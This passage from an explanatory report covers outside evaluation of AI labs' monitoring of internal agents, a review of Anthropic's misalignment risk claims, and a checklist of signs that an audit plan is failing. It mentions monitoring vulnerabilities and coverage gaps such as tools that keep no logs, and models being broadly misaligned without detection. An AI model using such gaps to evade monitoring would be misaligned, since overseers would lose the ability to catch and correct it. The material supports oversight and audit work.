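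Outside evaluators can find problems that a company's own tests miss. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of its monitoring of internal agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends making such visits continuous, with public reports at least every quarter. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have, but access alone may not be enough. When METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, they could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

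METR also reviewed the claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The report rates Anthropic's safeguards as likely to prevent catastrophe from some kinds of misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model is broadly misaligned without anyone knowing. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because monitoring or training would have prevented one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside. They also weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

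The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but did neither. If the reviewers are right, the case for low risk weakens as models become more capable, unless monitoring also improves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

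### Signs that an audit plan is failing

An earlier AISI study, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on 25 interviews with experts. It warns that developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so they could lose some of it without noticing. An organisation can watch for the following signs in its own audits:

- Auditors catch fewer planted cases than the plan assumes. At a recognition rate of 80%, they should catch about 48 of 60, and they would catch 41 or fewer only about 2% of the time.
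- The monitor flags more harmless runs than it should. With a 5% false alarm rate, 1,000 harmless runs should set off about 50 alarms, and 70 would be too many to put down to chance.
- The number of unread alerts grows from week to week, or the average time per audit falls although the records are no shorter.
- The share of agent activity that the monitor covers falls, for instance because a team has started using a tool that keeps no logs.
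- The time from a harmful step to its detection is longer than the time in which somebody could still undo the harm.
- Incidents mostly come to light in other ways, such as through customers or outside researchers. If audits should catch half of all attacks but caught only one of the last ten known incidents, the chance of a result that bad is about 1%.
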